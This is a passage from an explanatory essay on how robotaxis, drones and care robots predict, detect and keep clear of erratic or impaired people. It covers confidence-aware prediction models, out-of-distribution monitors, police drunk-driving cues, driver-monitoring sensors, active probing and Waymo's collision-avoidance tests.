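Here γ lies between 0 and 1, and a lower γ means more distortion. At γ = 0.6, a 5% chance weighs as much as a 13% chance should. If the late fee were $50, accelerating at a 5% risk of a $500 ticket would cost $25 on average, and stopping would cost $50. With the risk weighted at 13%, accelerating seems to cost about $67, so stopping looks cheaper. In the model that Kwon and colleagues fitted to the answers, drivers likewise overestimated both the chance of a red light and the cost of running it. This model predicted people's choices much better than the noisily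 rational model at 5%, but no better at 95%, where most people chose the better option anyway. It could also fit simulated drivers with the opposite bias, who speed up when the light will almost certainly turn red.

In a second experiment, ten people stacked cups with a robot arm, choosing between a stable tower worth 20 points and one worth 105 points that collapsed 80% of the time. They built the stable tower in 75% of trials. A robot that modeled people as noisily rational expected them to build the other tower and kept reaching for the cup they wanted, so the work took longer than with a robot that modeled them as risk-aware. Kwon and colleagues call the stable tower suboptimal, which seems harsh. The risky tower was worth 21 points on average, and giving up one point for a certain result is hardly a mistake. Developers can mistake a preference they left out of their model for a bias.

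False beliefs also produce patterns. A driver who has joined a motorway in the wrong direction may hold the lane perfectly because they believe they are on the correct side. The resident may walk briskly and directly to where the dining room was in her previous home. Neither person's movement is noisy, so the remedy is to add the mistaken goal to the list of goals the agent considers. Fisac and colleagues show how to infer the goal and β together, so that the agent can conclude either that she is going somewhere else or that no goal on its list explains her movements. The wide forecast is then a fallback for goals that nobody listed.

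Drivers also differ in how much they care about other people's convenience. Social psychologists measure this as social value orientation, an angle φ in the formula

value = cos φ × own gain + sin φ × the other person's gain

When the angle φ is 0 degrees, only the driver's own gain counts, and at 45 degrees the other person's gain counts equally. Suppose that letting a robotaxi in delays a driver by one second and saves the taxi two. The driver gives way if 2 × sin φ is greater than cos φ, so at any angle above about 27 degrees. *Semi-Cooperative Planning in Mixed Human-Autonomous Environments* (Buckman, 2023) built this measure into planning software for cars and tested it in simulation and on one-tenth-scale vehicles. *Towards Autonomous Driving in Dense, Heterogeneous, and Unstructured Traffic* (Chandra, 2022) takes a related approach, rating drivers as aggressive or conservative from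 how they move. In traffic simulators, software that planned with these ratings had fewer collisions and deadlocks than methods based on deep reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error.

These richer models suit some agents better than others. Kwon and colleagues warn that the extra parameters can overfit when there is too little data, and their robot also needed to know the rewards and probabilities that the person faced. A powered wheelchair that has carried the same man for years might have enough data to learn how he weighs risks. A robotaxi that sees an oncoming driver for a few seconds can lower β, but it is unlikely to learn how that driver weighs risks.

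### Learned predictors and unfamiliar behaviour

Many newer prediction systems learn from recordings of traffic, sometimes hundreds of thousands of them, so they need no list of goals and have no β to lower. They assign probabilities to their forecasts, but Guo and Su (2026) point out in *Latent Dynamics-Aware OOD Monitoring for Trajectory Prediction with Provable Guarantees* that when accuracy collapses, the predicted paths often still look plausible and the stated uncertainty often doesn't rise. Several recent methods therefore add a separate monitor to detect unfamiliar behaviour.

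One kind of monitor tracks the predictor's own errors. The one in *Adaptive Multi-Modal Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles* (Guo and Su, 2025) keeps a running score. An error that looks more like trouble than like normal driving adds to the score, and one that looks normal subtracts from it, though never below zero. The monitor raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. The linen robot uses β in a similar way, since both methods accumulate evidence from successive surprises.

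Prediction errors are hard to interpret because they also rise and fall when nothing is wrong. Guo and Su found that errors switch between a low mode and a high mode. The high mode made up 6% of errors for one predictor on American highways and 42% for another in dense Beijing traffic. A single threshold would raise too many false alarms in the city or react too slowly on the highway, so their monitor estimates the current mode and adjusts to it. It raised the alarm after an average of 8.2 time steps when it had a description of unfamiliar errors, and after 12.4 without one. At ten steps a second, either delay would be roughly one second.

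Their 2026 monitor also tracks how each error follows from the one before, and it needs no description of the unfamiliar errors. When set to catch 95% of the unfamiliar cases, it raised false alarms on 24% of normal data from highways, 31% from mixed city traffic and 39% from dense Beijing streets. It did better than every method it was compared with, but these rates are still high, and the worst is on crowded streets, where pedestrians are most common.

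*Forecasting the Past* (De Vita, Wiederer and Belagiannis, 2026) uses the path a road user has already followed, so it doesn't have to wait for a new forecast to fail. It forecasts the second half of that path from the first and compares the result with what happened. The score is the size of the gradient, which measures how strongly the network's internal representation would have to change to fit the path. The forecasting error alone was almost useless as a score.

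De Vita and colleagues report how often a randomly chosen unfamiliar scene scores higher than a randomly chosen familiar one, where chance is 50%. On a large driving dataset, their method reached 71.0%, against 56.8% for the best earlier method. The unfamiliar scenes there came from new cities and from rain, sleet and snow, so the result shows little about strange behaviour. In a second test, closer to that problem, they removed left turns, right turns or fast driving from the training data, and the method picked out the removed manoeuvres 70% to 79% of the time. But these results varied more between runs, and the removed manoeuvres often scored lower than familiar ones, the reverse of what the method assumes.

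The method did best in a simple highway simulator, where it separated 1,000 safe episodes from 1,000 that were one second away from a collision. It scored between 95.8% and 99.9%, depending on the road layout. But software controlled the car in those episodes, so the mistakes were the software's rather than a person's.

None of these results can be ranked against the drone experiment, which measured distance and flight time. The tests also used different kinds of unfamiliar movement. Guo and Su created theirs by altering recorded paths. In the 2026 work, the changes averaged half a metre and never exceeded one metre. They present this as a stand-in for hazards such as snow or unexpected pedestrian behaviour, though it is a mild one, since someone who stumbles off a kerb moves further.

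Inferring β gives the planner a wider forecast that it can use at once. An alarm only signals that the forecast is bad, and Guo and Su leave what the car should then do to future work. A car could sensibly drive on the learned forecast while it performs well and fall back on wide bounds when the alarm sounds. For more than four seconds in Tempe, Uber's software mispredicted the movements of a woman who was walking steadily. That is several times the delay of these monitors, so one could have raised the alarm in time, provided that it kept its running score whenever the software changed her label.

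### Reactions, crowds and collapse

Fisac and colleagues assume that the person ignores the drone, which is true of recorded walkers, but real people respond to it. *Safety Assurances for Human-Robot Interaction via Confidence-aware Game-theoretic Human Models* (Tian, Sun and colleagues, 2021) models a meeting between two cars as a game in which the human driver either leads and expects the robot car to adapt, or follows and makes room. The software infers the driver's role and β together. It then discards very unlikely manoeuvres and guards against the worst of the rest, so a vaguer forecast makes the robot car more cautious.

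In a simulated roundabout with a driver who behaved as the model predicted, this safety system overrode the robot car's planner about a fifth as often as a worst-case system, which guarded against every possible manoeuvre. Tian and colleagues also simulated a distracted driver who held the controls constant and ignored the robot car. The safety system then became nearly as cautious as the worst-case one, and there were no collisions. When they removed only model confidence from the system, it assumed the distracted driver would react, and 25% of the encounters ended in a collision.

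That 25% is probably the best argument for estimating model confidence around impaired drivers, even though it comes from a simulation. A robotaxi can merge only by assuming that other drivers will respond to it, and an impaired driver is the least likely to respond. The weaving driver may be harder to recognise than the simulated one, because a correction back into lane can look like a response to the taxi. An agent could test this by slowing or edging over and watching how the other driver reacts, but doing so could make matters worse.

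Crowds also slow prediction down. *A Scalable Framework For Real-Time Multi-Robot, Multi-Human Collision Avoidance* (Bajcsy, Herbert and colleagues, 2018) demonstrated confidence-aware prediction with two robots and two people. *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation* (Lu, Bui and colleagues, 2026) moved the calculation to a graphics processor and reached about 125 forecasts a second for one person. With five people in a room of 9.6 by 5.4 metres, the method still produced 11 forecasts a second, which was faster than the robot could replan its route.

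Space therefore replaced speed as the bottleneck. With several people in the room, the forecasts covered most of the free floor and the robot became too cautious. Lu and colleagues solved this by assuming that anyone the camera detected as standing still would not move fast. That assumption is reasonable for shoppers looking at a shelf but poor for a care home, where a resident may stand still for a minute and then step straight out. The robot also had some near-misses, which Lu and colleagues attributed to tracking errors and to people not matching the model. People often changed their own movements in response to the robot.

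More computing does not help an agent anticipate a sudden collapse. β falls only after the person has done something odd, and a driver may drive perfectly until a seizure starts. The formula also assigns probability only to the actions on its list. In Fisac and colleagues' model, a person could only walk at about one metre per second or stand still, so a fall had zero probability at any β, including β = 0. The only protection is for the agent to keep room in reserve, however predictable the person seems.

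Erratic movement that soon stops is nearly as hard to handle. The linen robot's confidence in its predictions recovered after four ordinary choices, and the drone's software is designed to give old observations less weight over time. This is right for someone who stepped round a spill, because the spill explains the whole episode. But a drunk driver who holds the lane for ten seconds after two drifts is still drunk, and a robotaxi that no longer takes the drifts into account will pass too close. How long an agent should give weight to erratic movement depends on its cause, which β does not indicate.

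## Judging whether someone is impaired

A robotaxi can give a weaving car more room without judging whether its driver is impaired. That judgement mainly helps the robotaxi decide how long to stay cautious after the car straightens up.

Judging whether someone is impaired matters more when the agent has to interact with them than when it only has to get past them. A warning helps only if the person can understand it, and a beep that stops a distracted nurse may mean nothing to a resident with dementia. Someone who is ill may need help, so steering round them may not be enough. An impaired person's instructions may also be unreliable. For example, a passenger who asks a robotaxi to let them out on a motorway may not know where they are.

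When none of this applies, the agent is usually better off not guessing whether someone is impaired. The linen robot can just stop, so a correct guess about the resident wouldn't help it, and a wrong one could stay in its records.

### What an outside observer can see

NHTSA's *The Visual Detection of DWI Motorists* (2010) lists 24 cues that American police can use to judge from the way someone drives whether they are driving while impaired (DWI). Here, DWI means driving with a blood alcohol level of .08 or more.

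| Kind of problem | Examples | Probability of DWI |
|---|---|---|
| Lane position | Weaving, drifting, straddling a line, turning too wide | 50–75% |
| Speed and braking | Jerky stops, varying speed, driving at least 10 mph under the limit | 45–70% |
| Vigilance | Driving on the wrong side, reacting slowly to traffic signals | 55–65% |
| Judgement | Following too closely, unsafe lane changes, driving off the roadway | 35–90% |

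A random traffic stop at night finds a drunk driver about 3% of the time. Weaving alone raises the probability to more than 50%, and weaving plus any other cue raises it to at least 65%. Once the car has stopped, slurred speech, fumbling with a licence and a smell of alcohol each raise it to at least 85%. A robotaxi won't get close enough to an oncoming driver to detect these last cues, but it could hear its own passenger slurring.

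These figures come from research done in the 1990s. For *The Detection of DWI at BACs Below 0.10* (BAC is blood alcohol concentration), Stuster (1997) had several hundred officers record what they saw at more than 12,000 traffic stops. His three field studies give quite different impressions of how well weaving within a lane indicates impairment.

| Field study | Stops | DWI among all drivers stopped | DWI among those weaving in their lane |
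|---|---|---|---|
| Special drink-driving patrols in Los Angeles | 365 | 33% | 37% |
| Five agencies in California and Utah | 5,091 | 2.5% | 48% |
| Eleven agencies in eleven states | 4,604 | 12% | 52% |

(The last row counts arrests, and the other two count breath or blood tests at .08 or above.) In the five-agency study, weaving made a driver about 19 times as likely to be over the limit as the average driver stopped, but in Los Angeles it made almost no difference. The Los Angeles officers were looking for drunk drivers on weekend nights, and presumably most of the cars they stopped already looked suspicious.

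These figures also cover only drivers whom police chose to stop. Stuster notes that officers usually let a slightly weaving car carry on while they watched for further signs, so a driver who straightened up might never enter the data. This probably makes weaving look like stronger evidence of drinking than it would be for a taxi watching ordinary traffic. But officers in the five-agency study tested only drivers who showed some sign of drinking, and they will have missed a few drinkers, which makes weaving look like weaker evidence.

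Some of the worst driving came from people who had drunk no alcohol. One officer counted eleven cues, including weaving, swerving and nearly hitting another vehicle, and found that the driver had been falling asleep. Another weaving driver was eating dinner. A third had dropped her purse when the "check engine" light startled her, and was trying to pick up its contents while driving. The sleepy driver was impaired, and all three were dangerous to be near, so a taxi that mistook them for drunk would still have been right to keep away.

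Drivers who have drunk only a little are much harder to spot. Stuster found no cue that reliably picked out blood alcohol levels below .08. The cues also depend on the vehicle. NHTSA's *The Detection of DWI Motorcyclists* gives a separate list, and trouble balancing at a stop is among the best signs on it. A developer can't apply the list for cars to cyclists, wheelchair users or people on foot.

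Software can watch for the same movements. In *Classification of Driver Behaviour Using External Observation Techniques for Autonomous Vehicles*, Nell and Gilroy (2025) used an ordinary dashcam to track the car ahead and the lane markings on either side. Their system raises a "distracted driver" alarm when the car is moving sideways and is more than 40 pixels from the centre of its lane, and an "impaired driver" alarm when the car has changed sideways direction three times.

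To test the system, Nell and Gilroy had a driver stage distracted and impaired driving on roads with no other vehicles or pedestrians. The driver repeatedly crossed the lane boundary and came back to imitate distraction, and steered alternately left and right to imitate impairment. They report that the alarms worked reliably in these tests but give no accuracy figures. Potholes and uneven roads set off false alarms, and rain, fog and faded markings also made the system less reliable. Setting the threshold in pixels is another weakness, because 40 pixels is a small shift for a nearby car and a large one for a distant car.

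The bigger limitation is that the driver in the tests was neither distracted nor impaired. The system recognised two patterns of steering, and the researchers labelled one as distraction and the other as impairment. A real drunk driver may drift across the line once and come back, which this system would classify as distraction. The two patterns would be more useful without the labels to a planner that only needs to know how much room to leave.

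### What sensors inside the vehicle can add

A 2021 US law requires regulators to mandate impaired-driving prevention technology in new cars. Sensors inside a vehicle can observe the driver as well as how the vehicle moves. The added information about the driver is useful, but it is no less ambiguous than information about the driving.

A camera that tracks a driver's gaze can show where the driver is looking, but not what the driver has taken in. *Behavioral Research and Practical Models of Drivers' Attention* (2021), a survey of the field, treats gaze as a proxy for attention and describes research still under way into how people process what they look at. A driver who stares fixedly at the road may be concentrating hard, but NHTSA lists staring straight ahead as a sign that a driver is drunk.

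Looking away is just as hard to interpret, since a good driver approaching a junction looks left and right. To account for this, the classifier described in *Classification of Safety Driver Attention During Autonomous Vehicle Operation* (2023) combines footage from a camera aimed at the driver with data about the vehicle and its surroundings. The data came from seven people who took turns supervising the vehicle on one route, for 25 laps in total.

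Physiological sensors can pick up changes that a camera misses. *Maintaining driver attentiveness in shared-control autonomous driving* (2021) combines eye-tracking glasses with a smartwatch that measures heart rate and sweating to grade the driver as attentive, semi-attentive or inattentive. But heart rate and sweating vary a lot from person to person.

*Human-Centered Non-Intrusive Driver State Modeling Using Personalized Physiological Signals* (Puertas-Ramirez, Fernandez-Matellan and colleagues, 2026) measured how much better software judges a driver's awareness when it is trained on that driver's own data. Four men wore a medical-grade wristband on public highways while supervising a Toyota Prius that steered and braked for itself. A co-pilot took them through 16 scenarios, some with deliberate inattention. The software then sorted each 30 seconds of data into one of four levels of awareness.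 It was right 93% of the time when trained on the same man's data, but only 54% of the time when trained on the other three men's data. Guessing would be right about 25% of the time.

The 93% is probably too high. A new 30-second sample began every three seconds, so neighbouring samples shared 27 seconds of data. The researchers assigned samples to training and testing at random, so many test samples must have been near copies of training samples. The 54% doesn't have this problem, and it is the figure that applies to a driver who is new to the car, such as a hire-car customer. The general models also performed unevenly across drivers, catching 96% of one man's moments of lowest awareness and 49% of another's.

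### A test case: Parkinson's disease at the wheel

Much of the research on monitoring drivers focuses on temporary states such as drowsiness, in which people blink more, keep their eyes closed for longer and tilt their heads. In *SAFE-D*, Cao, Huang and colleagues (2025) set out to detect a chronic illness, Parkinson's disease, from the driver's use of the steering wheel and pedals alone. After interviewing specialists, they chose tremor, stiffness and slow movement as the symptoms that affect driving most directly.

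The data came from people driving with a Logitech gaming wheel and pedals on urban, rural and mixed maps in CARLA, a driving simulator. None of them were patients. Cao and colleagues altered recordings of normal driving by adding a tremor of four to six cycles a second on straight roads. On bends, they added sudden jolts of artificial noise to imitate stiffness and slowness. This gave them 7,822 normal samples and 6,351 altered ones.

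The software works on four seconds of driving at a time, in three steps:

1. It puts the steering, accelerator and brake signals on a common scale and a common clock of 30 readings a second.
2. One part of a neural network looks at the whole four seconds, to see how the three controls work together through a turn, say. Another part looks at one-second pieces, where a brief jolt is easier to find. The network learns how much weight to give each signal and each piece.
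3. It combines the two views and labels the sample normal or abnormal.

Cao and colleagues tested the model on the 15% of samples they had held back, and it was right 96.8% of the time on average. Using all three controls instead of one improved accuracy by about 22%, which makes sense if a turn requires the hands and feet to work together. An existing type of network, adapted to the same data, came within 2.6% of the model's accuracy, so the design matters less than one would think from the comparison with older methods.

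The 96.8% measures how well the software finds noise that researchers added to healthy people's driving. Real patients may slow down, grip the wheel harder or avoid busy roads, which the data don't capture. Cao and colleagues say they are still discussing with medical institutions how to use real driving data while protecting privacy and safety. They also point out that other conditions, such as essential tremor, can look similar, and present the system as a prompt for a medical check, not a diagnosis.

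Even a system that detected Parkinson's perfectly could not reliably identify unsafe drivers. Cao and colleagues cite earlier research in which about 60% of people with the disease were still driving, and many of them may do so safely. A car deciding whether to intervene needs evidence of whether this driver can brake in time today. A diagnosis is weak evidence of that, and using age, which is even easier to collect, also raises the problem of discrimination.

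### From a cue to a probability

The police guide's 50% applies to cars that officers have stopped, so a robotaxi needs its own calculation for the weaving car at 2 a.m. The figures here are illustrative. Suppose that 2% of drivers on the road at that hour are drunk, that 30% of drunk drivers weave while the taxi is watching, and that 1% of sober drivers do. Out of 10,000 drivers:

- 200 are drunk, and 60 of them weave.
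- 9,800 are sober, and 98 of them weave.

The probability that a weaving driver is drunk is therefore 60 ÷ (60 + 98), or 38%. Weaving is 30 times as common among drunk drivers as among sober ones, but there are 49 sober drivers for every drunk one, so most weaving drivers are sober.

The estimated probability that a weaving driver is drunk depends heavily on the conditions. If 3% of drivers are drunk, it rises to 48%. On a weekday morning, when 0.2% are drunk, it falls to 6%. If a strong crosswind makes 3% of sober drivers weave at 2 a.m. instead of 1%, it falls to 17%. A taxi that assigned every weaving driver the same probability of being drunk would be badly wrong for most of the week.

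The taxi learns even less when a driver doesn't weave. In the example, 140 of the 200 drunk drivers don't weave while the taxi is watching, a miss rate of 70%. Among drivers who hold their lane, 1.4% are drunk, only slightly less than the 2% among all drivers.

A second cue can help a great deal. Suppose the weaving car then sits at a green light for several seconds, which 20% of drunk drivers do but only 2% of sober ones. If the two cues were unrelated, 12 of the 60 drunk weavers and about 2 of the 98 sober weavers would do both, and the probability that the driver is drunk would rise to 86%.

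The cues are related, though. Many sober people who weave are tired or looking at a phone, which also makes them slow at a green light. If 10% of sober weavers miss the light, rather than 2%, then about 10 of the 98 show both cues and the probability is only 55%. In the extreme case, the second cue measures the same thing as the first. A car that swerves round a pothole moves sideways, changes direction and leaves the centre of its lane, and software that counted these as three separate cues would greatly overestimate the chance that the driver is impaired.

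Stuster's data show the same weakening in practice. In the eleven-agency study, there was about one drunk driver for every four sober ones among drivers who showed only one of the guide's cues. Among those who showed two, about as many were drunk as sober. With three cues there were two drunk drivers for every sober one, with four there were three, and with five or more there were nearly five. The second cue multiplied the odds that a driver was drunk by almost four, but the fourth multiplied them by only one and a half. If every further cue had been as informative as the second, there would have been more than 50 drunk drivers for each sober one at five cues.

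Repeated readings from one sensor have the same problem. In a real car, SAFE-D would start a new four-second sample every three seconds, or 1,200 an hour. If it misjudged 3.2% of a healthy driver's samples, that driver would get about 38 false alarms an hour. Cao and colleagues intend the system to build up evidence over a long period, which would deal with random errors. It would not help a healthy driver who is always jerky with the pedals, because that habit would keep producing the same error.

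A taxi can sometimes check for a shared cause by watching other traffic. If the next three cars also swerve at the same spot, the road is the likely explanation. Otherwise the taxi has to act on an estimate like 38% that the driver is impaired, which is ample reason to keep its distance but not a good reason to do anything a sober driver could fairly resent.

### Provoking a reaction

The methods so far rely on watching the person, but an agent can also do something and see how the person responds, which is known as active probing. Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016) developed this approach in *Information Gathering Actions over Human Internal State* to help a car determine whether another driver is paying attention.

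Suppose a robot car and a human-driven car are both waiting to enter a junction. While the robot car stands still, attentive and distracted drivers behave much the same, so it can learn little about the other driver's attention by watching. If it edges forward, an attentive driver will probably slow down and a distracted one probably won't.

The robot car measures its uncertainty as

H = −p × log₂ p − (1 − p) × log₂ (1 − p)

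where p is the probability that the driver is attentive. H is 1 when p is 50%, the greatest possible uncertainty, and falls towards 0 as p approaches 0% or 100%. To take some invented numbers, let 90% of attentive drivers slow down when the car edges forward, and 20% of distracted ones. Starting from p = 50%, the car would move to 82% if the driver slows and to 11% if the driver does not. Weighted by how likely each outcome is, H falls on average from 1 to about 0.6. The software looks for the sequence of movements that should reduce H most. It also adds a term for ordinary driving goals, such as avoiding a collision, because otherwise the most informative movement might be to pull straight out in front of somebody.

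Sadigh and colleagues predicted drivers' reactions using a form of the noisily rational model, with values learned from people driving in a simulator. They modeled a distracted driver by reducing the weight given to avoiding collisions. This is a crude model of distraction and an even cruder model of drunkenness, since drunk drivers may care about collisions as much as anyone but react late.

In the main test, eight people aged 21 to 26 drove in a simple two-dimensional simulator with a steering wheel and pedals. In some runs they paid attention to the road, and in others they played a game on a phone. The robot car probed them by nudging into their lane on a highway, braking in front of them, or inching into a junction. It assigned a higher probability to the driver's true state when it probed than when it only watched, for both attentive and distracted drivers. It also backed off when a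 driver seemed distracted, by returning to its lane, braking less, or reversing out of the junction.

Later work has extended the idea without bringing it much closer to impaired drivers. In *Active Probing and Influencing Human Behaviors Via Autonomous Agents* (Wang, Lyu and Dolan, 2023), the robot car chooses the action that should change its current belief the most. In one simulation, the driver behind the robot car preferred to travel at 25 metres per second but was stuck at the robot car's speed of about 20. After 50 seconds, a robot car that only watched estimated the driver's preferred speed at 19.9, while one that probed estimated it at 23.6. The robot car then used what it had learned to slow down and block the driver, so that the driver would change lanes. A real driver might well object to being studied and influenced in this way.

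Ji, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Internal State Estimation in Groups via Active Information Gathering*, apply probing to crowds. Their robot moves among people in ways meant to provoke a response, and estimates each person's personality from how they walk around it. In simulations with up to tens of people, probing cut the error by 29% compared with only watching, and cut the robot's uncertainty by 80%. It is worrying that uncertainty fell so much more than error, since the robot may act on its estimates, although the robot that only watched may have been too uncertain to begin with.

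Ji and colleagues also tried the method on autistic participants, in a computer game, and found that their estimated traits differed from those of other people. They regard this as a first step towards helping with diagnosis. But the difference, like a low β, is ambiguous. It may show only that the model fits autistic people less well, since it was not built from their behaviour.

### When the test is the danger

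A probe is informative only if inattentive people respond to it differently from attentive ones, and on a road the difference is usually that inattentive drivers fail to get out of the way. Probing is therefore most likely to hurt the people it is meant to identify. Sadigh and colleagues acknowledge that exploring safely is crucial, that they did not test whether people would accept being probed, and that a probe might make a defensive driver aggressive.

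When a robotaxi brakes to test the driver behind, the risk of a collision grows the longer that driver fails to react. If both cars are travelling at 20 m/s, 20 metres apart, and the robotaxi brakes gently at 2 m/s² for two seconds, it slows to 16 m/s. If it then holds that speed and the other driver does nothing, the gap shrinks by 4 metres during the braking and by another 4 metres every second afterwards. A driver who looks up from a phone four seconds after the braking starts still has 8 metres left, but one who has passed out hits the taxi at six seconds.

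The taxi can end this test by speeding up again as soon as it sees no reaction, if the road ahead is clear, but it can't undo a test that startles someone. If it edges towards the centre line to see whether the weaving driver responds, a drunk driver may wrench the wheel. Similarly, if the robot in the corridor rolls forward to find out whether the resident has noticed it, she could step back and fall. Simulator results from phone users are poor evidence about either person, because the phone users reacted normally once they looked up.

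A probe is easier to defend if it is safe even when the person reacts badly or not at all. Slowing down far from an oncoming car meets that condition, and so does having a robot stop several metres from the resident and ask her a question. The result should also be able to change what the agent does. If the taxi will pull over for the weaving car whether the driver is drunk, asleep or searching for a purse, it has no reason to run the test.

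## Keeping clear of erratic people

Besides pulling over, the robotaxi can keep clear of the weaving car by slowing down, widening the gap, giving up its right of way, changing lane or route, stopping where it is, or swerving. It should consider these options in roughly that order, because the early ones have few drawbacks and are easy to undo, while stopping or swerving can itself cause a crash.

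*Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall et al., 2020) is a useful record of how avoidance fails. It covers 6.1 million miles around Phoenix, Arizona, nearly all driven in 2019 with a human operator ready to take over, and lists 47 contacts, including the slightest. Eighteen of these happened, and Waymo's simulations predicted that the other 29 would have happened if the operator had not taken over. Nearly all involved a mistake or a broken rule by somebody else. The software is long out of date, so the rates no longer apply, but the ways other people run into a careful car have probably not changed much.

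### From slowing down to swerving

Slowing early helps no matter what is wrong with the other driver. At 20 m/s, a taxi that takes half a second to respond and brakes at 4 m/s² needs 60 metres to stop. At 15 m/s it needs 36. The main danger in slowing is being hit from behind. Schwall and colleagues list 16 rear-end events, and in 15 of them the other vehicle ran into the Waymo, usually at low speed. Slowing also tempts people to overtake. In four simulated events, a driver tried to pass on the right of a Waymo that was slowing down to turn right. A taxi that slows gradually, well before the weaving car arrives, gives the drivers behind it time to notice.

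A wider gap helps most behind an erratic driver, where the agent can assume harder braking by the car ahead in its following-distance formula, though other drivers may then move into the space. Moving sideways helps much less. A taxi two metres wide, driving in the middle of a 3.5-metre lane, can move at most 75 centimetres further from the centre line. If an oncoming car drifts towards it at half a metre per second, that gives the taxi another second and a half but takes it closer to cyclists and parked cars.

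Giving up the right of way delays a car by a few seconds and can prevent serious crashes. In 11 of the 47 events, another driver failed to give way to a Waymo that was going straight on, and five of those set off an airbag. Waymo's policy allows its cars to yield even when they have the right of way, for example to an incautious driver. But the driver behind doesn't expect a car to stop at a green light. A stopped taxi can also hide a pedestrian from drivers in the next lane, so yielding to someone who is drunk may encourage them to walk in front of drivers who can't see them.

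Changing route is safest when the agent does it early. The linen robot can take another corridor, and the taxi can turn off before the weaving car reaches it. Changing lanes at the last moment is riskier, because the agent has to predict the traffic in the new lane too. In one simulated event, the Waymo moved sideways in front of a driver who was going more than 30 mph over the speed limit. Both changes also leave other people exposed to the erratic person.

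Stopping removes the taxi's own speed from a collision, but the other car can still hit it hard. One night in Phoenix, a car came the wrong way down a Waymo's lane. In the simulation, the Waymo braked fully and stopped, and the other car hit it at 29 mph. Waymo assumed that the driver would do nothing to avoid the crash, because the driving suggested severe impairment or fatigue. Only leaving the lane would have helped. Stopping can also surprise people on foot. In the three events that involved a pedestrian or cyclist, the Waymo had just stopped, and the person ran into its side. The linen robot should therefore stop several metres short of the resident, so that she doesn't walk into an obstacle she expected to keep moving.

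At high speed, a car can swerve clear in less distance than it needs to stop. A car that accelerates sideways at 4 m/s² moves over two metres in one second, ignoring the time needed to straighten up. At 20 m/s, it travels 20 metres in that second, but it would need 50 metres to stop if it braked at the same rate. At 5 m/s, braking takes about three metres and swerving takes five. The two distances are equal at 8 m/s, or 18 mph.

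Swerving also relies more than any other manoeuvre on guessing what the other person will do. A driver who wakes up halfway across the centre line will probably steer back, and a taxi that has swerved into that driver's lane will then meet the car head-on. If nobody is standing at the kerb, swerving towards it at least leaves both escape routes open to the other driver.

Sometimes an agent has very little time to respond. The Machine Record's *A car that had struck a pedestrian on Venice Boulevard* describes a crash in Los Angeles on 26 July 2026 in which a car hit a pedestrian, crossed the double yellow lines and ran into the front left of a Waymo carrying two passengers. Both passengers reported injuries. ABC7 San Francisco's *Woman critically injured in 2-car crash involving Waymo vehicle in Southern California* (2026) adds that the pedestrian had been pushing a cart across the street.

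### Waymo's imaginary driver

Waymo has also tested its software on reconstructions of fatal crashes that happened in Chandler, Arizona, between 2008 and 2017. Scanlon and colleagues at Waymo simulated the company's car in place of the drivers involved and reported the results in 2021. When the Waymo replaced the driver who started the conflict, it avoided every crash. When it replaced the driver who had to respond, it avoided 82% of the crashes and made another 10% less severe. In the remaining 8%, another vehicle hit it from behind.

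The perfect score in the starting role is expected, because a car that doesn't drink, speed or run red lights removes the cause of the crash. Only the score in the responding role measures how well the car copes with erratic people. That score needs to be compared with a good human driver's, because such a driver might also have avoided most of those crashes.

Waymo compared its system with NIEON, a model of a non-impaired driver with eyes on the conflict. According to The Robot Report, NIEON prevented 62% of the Chandler crashes and cut the risk of serious injury by 84%, while the Waymo prevented 75% and cut the risk by 93%. The gap between the two is much smaller than the gap between either of them and the people who actually crashed.

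NIEON's most important setting is how quickly it responds. Waymo (2022) introduced the method, and Kusano, Beatty and colleagues (2022), in *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System*, explain how the company uses it. Researchers took recordings of real drivers who had their eyes on the road when a conflict began. For each conflict they marked when the surprising event started and when the surprise was complete, and called the time between the two the ramp-up time. They then fitted a straight line:

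response time = intercept + slope × ramp-up time

In an example with invented numbers, the intercept is 0.4 seconds and the slope is 0.6. If a child runs out from behind a van and the ramp-up time is 0.3 seconds, NIEON responds after 0.58 seconds. If a car drifts across the line over two seconds, NIEON responds after 1.6 seconds. Lowering the intercept makes NIEON respond faster in every conflict, a bit like choosing a quicker driver from the population. Waymo uses a lower intercept for conflicts with pedestrians and cyclists than for conflicts with vehicles, so its software has to beat a quicker driver when the person at risk has no car to protect them.

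This works well for a single sudden event but less well for the weaving car, because a slow drift has no obvious starting point. Kusano and colleagues acknowledge that some scenarios need expert judgement. Someone who has already watched the car drift twice will also be ready for the third time. Measuring response time from the start of the third drift therefore makes the human benchmark too slow, which makes the machine look better than it should.

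Before it began driverless service in San Francisco and central Phoenix, Waymo tested its software in more than 13,000 simulated conflicts started by other road users. Pedestrians and cyclists were involved in 48% of them. Waymo compared the software with NIEON, a model of a human driver who never looks away from the road. In each of 35 groups of conflicts, the software had to have no more collisions than NIEON and no more collisions likely to cause serious injury. It met this standard. The standard is fairly demanding because NIEON is always attentive and, unlike a human driver, can try braking, swerving left and swerving right, with only the best result counted.

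The tests are weaker on the side effects of avoidance. They don't model whether a third driver hits the Waymo after it stops or changes lane, because that would require predicting how more people behave. The collision count also excludes impacts to the Waymo's rear and any that happen while it is stationary. The tests also don't cover every kind of conflict. When Waymo reviewed 419 simulated collisions based on its road testing, 106 were of a kind missing from its library of conflicts. Many of those involved vehicles leaving driveways or parking spaces in novel ways.

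In a group of conflicts with crossing pedestrians, a new version of Waymo's software had more simulated collisions than the old one, but this probably wasn't a failure. The old version braked lightly and passed close to the pedestrian, while the new one braked earlier and harder. Waymo kept the new behaviour because it still met the standard.

Braking can add collisions, as this example shows. A car five metres long is travelling at 10 m/s (22 mph), 12 metres short of the place where a woman is about to cross. If it carries on, it is past that place after 1.7 seconds. If it responds in half a second and brakes at 4 m/s², it can't stop in time and takes 2.5 seconds to get past.

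| When she steps out | Car that carries on | Car that brakes |
|---|---|---|
| After 2 seconds | Misses her | She walks into its side |
| After 1 second | Hits her at 10 m/s | Hits her at 6.6 m/s |

Braking turns the near miss into a bump, but it also removes more than half the energy from the worst collision. If the woman is drunk or confused, the car can't predict when she will step out, so it is better to risk the bump. A developer who counts contacts without considering their severity would choose the car that doesn't brake.

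### What the road record shows

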